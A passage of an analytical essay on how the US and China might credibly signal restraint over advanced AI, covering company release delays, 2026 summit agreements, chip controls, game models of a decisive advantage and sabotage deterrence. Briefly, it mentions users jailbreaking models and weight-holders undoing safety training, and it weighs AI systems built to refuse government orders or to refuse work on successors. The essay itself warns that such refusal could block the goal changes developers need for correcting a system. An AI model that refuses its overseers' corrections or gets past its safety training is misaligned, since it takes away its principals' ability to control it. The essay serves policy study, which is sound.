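Interpretable models fit the theory least well. A developer may give up some performance now and recover the cost later because the systems are easier to trust and repair. But in Quek's definition the sender recovers its costs by doing what it said it would do, and a greedy state would gain the same benefit from interpretable models without showing restraint. A deposit that an outside body returned only as long as inspectors found no breach would come much closer to that definition.

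### The three case studies

*Decoding Intentions* applies all four mechanisms to military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' release of language models. In the military case, Imbrie and colleagues also suggest marking AI-enabled weapons with emblems. An emblem could help a rival attribute an incident correctly in peacetime, but an attacker could leave it off.

They use "democratic AI" to mean building human rights, privacy and civil liberties into the technology. They suggest, for example, that democracies commit in advance to particular responses if someone uses AI to attack their societies. They warn that this programme could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy and cause a rift with partners who don't share its principles. The programme also offers China little reassurance. A commitment to respond to attacks is a deterrent threat, and if Beijing thinks Washington's underlying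 objection is to China's form of government, it will expect no change in its AI policy to satisfy Washington.

The third case study compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's dangers and the company's efforts to reduce them. Writing the card took work, and admitting to the dangers risked embarrassment. Imbrie and colleagues thought it largely failed as a signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI's earlier release of ChatGPT, in November 2022, had pushed competitors to rush out their own products. They call sending several signals at once "multivalent signaling", and in this case one signal undermined another.

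Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released something similarly capable. Imbrie and colleagues classify the lost revenue as an installment cost, because Anthropic would lose the money in the future and could not recover it. They consider the delay a more convincing signal than OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Toner, a coauthor, was then on OpenAI's board, and the comparison reportedly contributed to a rift between her and the chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before the board removed him in November 2023.

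### How much company restraint reveals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the decision "very commercially expensive" and described it as an attempt to avoid an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The cost makes the explanation more believable. But the delay ended once a competitor moved, so it showed that Anthropic was unwilling to start a race but gave less evidence of how it would behave during one. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing that frontier.

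On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its skill at cyberattacks. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners, so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar tools. The cognitive scientist Marcus was unimpressed, noting in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement and that it released Mythos with added guardrails two months later. A delay that raises a company's value is a weak signal of restraint, because a company that cared only about money might also choose it. Still, the two months may have helped defenders, whatever Anthropic's motives.

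Neither episode gives Beijing much evidence of American restraint. Restraint towards a rival means not using a capability against it, and the developer and the US government can still use a model that is withheld from the public. A powerful model available only to selected partners may even look more threatening than one anybody can buy.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a more ambitious form of restraint, in which AI companies would agree on capability limits and raise them only once developers had shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published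 his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

Kaplan's objection matters for credibility as well as for engineering. In the arithmetic above, a measure that companies can game lowers d, so even a large penalty would not make a company determined to cheat keep its promise. OpenAI gives up little by making the proposal until others accept it. Anthropic gave up slightly more by publishing the scores, because competitors can learn from them. Neither step binds a Chinese developer or either government.

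### The summits of 2026

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability." Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and found that Washington used the phrase to present a package of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine.

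During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council announced this in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. However, the White House said that the two presidents had agreed on the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text kept to "AI." The difference is trivial, but it shows that one government's account is not enough to establish what both leaders accepted.

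*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. A leader who sees little danger has less reason to hold back, so Trump's remarks make American promises of restraint harder to believe. But Xi gave up nothing by calling for human control. A state that is behind in a technology gains from limits on the state that is ahead, and would call for them whether or not it meant to observe them after catching up.

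The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China's account was more general, calling for AI to remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

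The table sorts these acts, along with two that the next paragraphs discuss.

| Act | Mechanism | Can the other side check it? | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Mostly cheap talk, with a small installment cost | Yes: officials either meet and answer or they don't | Beijing welcomed the dialogue |
| Xi's calls for human control | Cheap talk | No | Bessent presented human control as common ground |
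| Agreement on military decisions | Weakly tied hands, because it is unwritten | Hardly | China's account mentions only the general principle |
| US chip restrictions | Installment cost in lost sales, which signals resolve | Mostly, because the rules are public | Chinese commentators expected more of them |
| China's AI partnerships | Sunk and installment costs | Membership yes, intentions no | Chinese commentators said that Washington felt threatened |

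None of these acts clearly separates a security seeker from a greedy state, but the incident channel may still be the most useful of them. Even a greedy state wants to avoid an accidental war, so its willingness to use the channel reveals little about its aims. But the channel can help prevent such a war if it lets one side explain quickly that a system malfunctioned. Imbrie and colleagues recall that the United States benefited from its direct hotline to Moscow, which followed the Cuban missile crisis.

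The military agreement would be stronger in writing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their official accounts. Denying the agreement would therefore embarrass either government. China could deny Bessent's version with almost no consequences. His wording also doesn't specify which military actions count as "major" or how much a human has to do to be "involved."

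### Chip controls as a signal

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Such restrictions are good evidence that Washington will accept lost sales for American companies to stay ahead. They give little evidence of its motive, because it would restrict chips whether it was a security seeker that feared Chinese military AI or a greedy state that wanted to dominate China.

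Chip controls are also closer to what Schelling called brute force than to a deterrent threat, because they take away a capability directly and don't depend on China's decisions. Their supporters can reasonably call this an advantage, since the controls work without the United States having to trust Beijing. But they can weaken American promises. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators already expected further controls before the Washington summit and argued that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. In the terms used earlier, q is already high. If Beijing expects new restrictions however it behaves, an American offer to ease them in return for good behaviour gives it no reason to change.

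The tightening may have been meant to give Trump more leverage in Shenzhen. If so, it illustrates Yoder's point that a state bargaining for concessions has reason to look tougher than a state seeking to reassure. Relaxing the controls would not be a clear signal of restraint either, because a government might do it to satisfy chipmakers that want to sell to China.

### China's signals

In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss global rules for it, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The statement set no limit on China's own systems and offered no way to inspect them.

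China has put more effort into building institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South. An international body takes money and diplomatic effort to run, and its rules could eventually constrain China. But it would also be useful to a China that wanted to exploit a lead, because it could win markets for Chinese technology and support for Chinese standards. Chinese commentators treated the partnerships as a competitive success. They said Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, so they saw weakness in a willingness to talk that others might have seen as restraint.

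The organization would be better evidence of restraint if it gave outsiders the power to inspect Chinese data centres or to report on China's military use of AI. American offers should meet the same standard. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the Shenzhen agreement in writing and define its terms. That would make breaking it more politically damaging, but each government would still need a way to find out whether the other had broken it.

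## Whether a state with a decisive lead in AI could bind itself

Written terms and inspections restrain a state only while it would suffer for breaking its word, and a state far enough ahead in AI might have little to fear from anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could convince its rivals in advance that it would not exploit such a lead. The paper considers AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks. If only the United States had them, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

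Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive lead in AI is possible. But a rival government that expected another state to gain one might start a preventive war to stop that state before it became too strong. The United States could make such a war less likely by showing that it would not use AI to threaten its rivals' survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" them. This promise is narrow enough that the United States could keep it and still compete for markets or defend an ally.

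Patell and Guest argue that the United States would make the promise for its own benefit, not as a concession, because a war with a near-equal would do it great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory over the Soviet Union. Patell and Guest address the government, although companies build the systems, partly because rivals may not believe that the two are separate. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, with American state power.

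### Power shift and type shift

A promise made today would have to hold when the United States was far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney explains that states keep treaties largely because others would ostracise them and trade with them less if they didn't. A state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the rest of the world and stop caring about these consequences. Financial penalties could also become ineffective, since a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy.

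Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once they have the power to get more. Nobody has ever held the power that a decisive lead in AI would bring, so rivals have no record of how American officials behave with it.

### The game

Patell and Guest analyse both problems with a game between two states. The United States is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. The rival doesn't know which. The game then has three steps:

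1. The United States sends a signal of restraint that costs m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is greater than c.

Suppose c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. If no signal can change the rival's mind, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 percent, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than the cost of war. The table gives the payoffs of an aggressive United States under each of the four mechanisms.

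| Signal | The rival attacks | The US exploits its lead | The US holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −10 − m | 50 − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −10 | 50 − m | −m |
| Tying hands | −10 | 50 − m | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −10 − m | 50 − m | 0 |

With a sunk cost, an aggressive state does 50 better by exploiting its lead than by holding back, however large m is. The signal doesn't reveal the state's type either, because an aggressive state again has more to gain from being trusted. It would give up as much as 60 to avoid the war, while a restrained state would give up only 10. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

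Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize exploitation itself. Once m is at least V_D, even an aggressive state gains nothing by exploiting its lead, so both types send the signal and hold back. The signal can also separate the types, but only if an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its lead unused and risk the rival catching up.

It would be hard to find a penalty this large that would still apply after power had shifted. If the United States expected to escape it three times out of four, the penalty would have to be 200 instead of 50. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would impose it, particularly if the country seemed to benefit from the broken promise. They think ruling as a tyrant would have some disadvantages compared with growing rich in peace, but probably not enough to make the country keep its promise.

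The type shift problem is hard to solve in this game. Suppose the rival is sure that the United States is restrained today but thinks it may become aggressive by the time it has its advantage. The rival holds back only if it puts the chance of that change at c/V_B or less, which is 10 percent here. If the advantage were ten years away, the chance would have to stay close to 1 percent a year, even though the United States elects a president every four years and a new one could be more aggressive.

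Patell and Guest also apply this limit to tying hands, but it shouldn't matter when the penalty is large enough to bind an aggressive state. If the United States changed from restrained to aggressive, it would still lose by exploiting its lead. The penalty would fail only if new leaders valued dominance at more than m or found a way to avoid the penalty. The limit does apply to signals that work by revealing intentions, such as a record of restraint.

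### A larger prize in the two-round example

A shift in power also undermines Kydd's risky first step, because a decisive advantage makes later exploitation much more rewarding. In the earlier example, trust was 0.4 and a greedy state got 4 per unit of stakes by exploiting a trusting partner in the second round. Suppose it now gets X instead.

A greedy state will refuse to imitate the first step only if no more than 1/(0.4X + 0.6) of the stakes is left for the second round. A security seeker won't risk more than 80 percent of the stakes in the first round, so at least 20 percent must be left. Both conditions can hold only if X is 11 or less. If X is 20, the first step would have to put at least 88 percent of the stakes at risk, more than a security seeker would accept.

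### Removing the option

The United States could avoid the need for a penalty by making itself unable to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would limit what American AI systems can do, for example by leaving them unable to design new kinds of weapons. Another would leave the capabilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them against other countries, even if the government ordered it.

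Neither is possible with current techniques. Dangerous capabilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo that training.

A rival would also have to verify the guarantee, which would require evidence that the systems it knew about were safe and that the United States had no secret ones. Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending chip accounting until little of a country's computing power remains unexplained. He thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems, but points out that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

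Even a perfectly verified system might invent something dangerous. An AI that refused to design weapons could still help develop a sensor that made submarines easier to find, and the armed forces could then use the sensor without the AI.

The guarantee would also have to carry over to later models, since AI systems help build their successors. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They warn that this could be dangerous, because developers may need to change a system's goals to prevent an accident. Someone could also use the technique to make bad principles permanent.

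### What the United States could do soon

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no major technical breakthrough. AI companies publish model specifications, documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. These could include a guarantee to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. A government could get around such a document, so Patell and Guest would add public procedures for changing it and audits whenever anyone removed the guarantee.

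They would also give Congress more control over the use of force. Presidents have often begun limited military operations without its approval, and the Trump administration said it did not need approval for the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A new law would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. One earlier bill applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

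Secret operations and weapons need separate rules. The president can delay notice of a covert action or limit it to eight congressional leaders, and Patell and Guest suggest firm deadlines and wider notice. The secretary of defense can restrict reports on the department's most secret weapons programmes to a few senior members of the relevant committees and their staff. Patell and Guest would no longer allow this for weapons derived from AI.

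These measures would make an attack harder to launch quietly, but the loss they would impose on a determined president would probably be far smaller than V_D. Congress passed none of the three war powers bills that Patell and Guest cite. Closer oversight of secret programmes would also inform Congress, not Beijing, which would have to trust that legislators were willing to object. Patell and Guest agree that no single measure would be enough and hope that several together might be.

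### Escrow and weapons that cannot strike first

Three more speculative proposals are meant to create penalties or limits that would still hold after a shift in power. Under an escrow arrangement, a form of reducible cost, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait for that date and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which the United States could keep in another country indefinitely and use remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

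Chips also have an advantage over money, because losing them would reduce the power that the United States was trying to exploit. But the host would need to hold enough chips for their loss to matter, and a state with a decisive advantage might take them back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

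"Active shields," an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and the rival could confirm that nobody had altered them. Even then, the United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, since a machine can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

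The third proposal is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partial precedent, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty would be hard for a president to cancel, but a false alarm could disable the country's defences. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these proposals today and that it may be right to refuse.

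### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider promises of restraint hopeless. They write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy that Hendrycks had proposed earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a decisive advantage, using methods that range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but each does better by sabotaging the other.

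A threat of sabotage must come with a credible assurance that rivals will leave the rest of a state's AI industry alone if it keeps its AI research below the forbidden level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would allow air strikes as a last resort, includes part of such an assurance. Its notes say that any use of force should stop once the threat is gone.

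MAIM makes this assurance difficult to believe. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear red line, because a state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clearly communicated line as a condition of successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a line is fully autonomous AI research. AI already assists researchers, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge when assistance had become autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some ambiguity is useful and that governments could clarify their limits through dialogue. But ambiguity also raises the chance that a state will be punished even if it complies. So does the possibility of untraceable sabotage, because a state might attack a compliant project simply to slow down a competitor.

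The punishment may also be too small to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. In the first section's terms, H is then no larger than G, so (p − q)H can't exceed G even if sabotage is certain after defiance and impossible after compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the defiant state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face further escalation. They add that sabotage would still slow the project of a state it failed to deter. That may be true, but sabotage would then be brute force rather than deterrence.

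Restraint and sabotage may be less opposed than this dispute suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. By leaving its data centres exposed, the United States would give China a way to punish it, which is a form of tying hands. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists deliberate vulnerability as a possible reassurance measure. He cautions that it would be hard to arrange across so many private companies, and that a state can't maximise both protection and vulnerability.

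### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Both strategies respond to a danger that many analysts consider unlikely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the pessimistic case by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if dominance is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π to the attacker, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 1,000 and I is negligible, a state that valued dominance at 50 would need about a 95 percent chance of success. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race could not threaten such retaliation, because the winner would dominate it completely.

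James Fearon disputes this in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would require an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. The defender could move its missiles at random, use decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

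If Fearon is right, the rival's nuclear weapons would do much of what Patell and Guest want from a penalty. They would penalise an aggressive United States whoever was president, and Washington could not cancel the penalty. War would still be possible, as Mueller explains, because a Chinese government might attack if it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. He adds that China may have no interest in attacking, since it could let the United States develop the technology and then try to make better use of it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also doubts that superintelligence would create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

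In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mazarr argued that the most advanced AI would arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance. Fast progress alone doesn't refute him. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that the gap between the United States and China is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its systems remain nearly as good as America's.

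Mazarr also doubts that preventive war would work, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. In the game, war always stops the American lead. If war succeeded only half the time, the rival would attack only if the chance of exploitation were above 20 percent, rather than 10.

He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, but admits that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough. His main proposal is resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Resilience would make a preventive attack less attractive, but it would also remove the vulnerability that might have reassured China.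 It is therefore better suited to a world where a decisive advantage is unlikely than to one where such an advantage is close.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to economic strength at home. In their view, China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, so Washington could rely less on punitive trade restrictions, which might ease some of Beijing's fears. But they also want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, and a country that withdrew its troops while building the world's most powerful AI systems would not have shown how it intended to use those systems.

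### When rivals are uncertain

Patell and Guest concede that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that was confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They think the task is much easier if the rival has doubts. Suppose the rival would attack if it put the overall risk at 10 percent or more, and that it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, so the United States only has to bring the last estimate below 40 percent to prevent an attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to bring the last below 10 percent.

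A promise of restraint might need to last only a few years if the rival expected to catch up by then.

The same uncertainty means a signal can backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have them soon. If the rules lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation to 35 percent but raised its estimate of the chance of American success from 50 to 60 percent, the overall risk would be 10.5 percent and the rival would still attack. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this danger, because new rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was coming.
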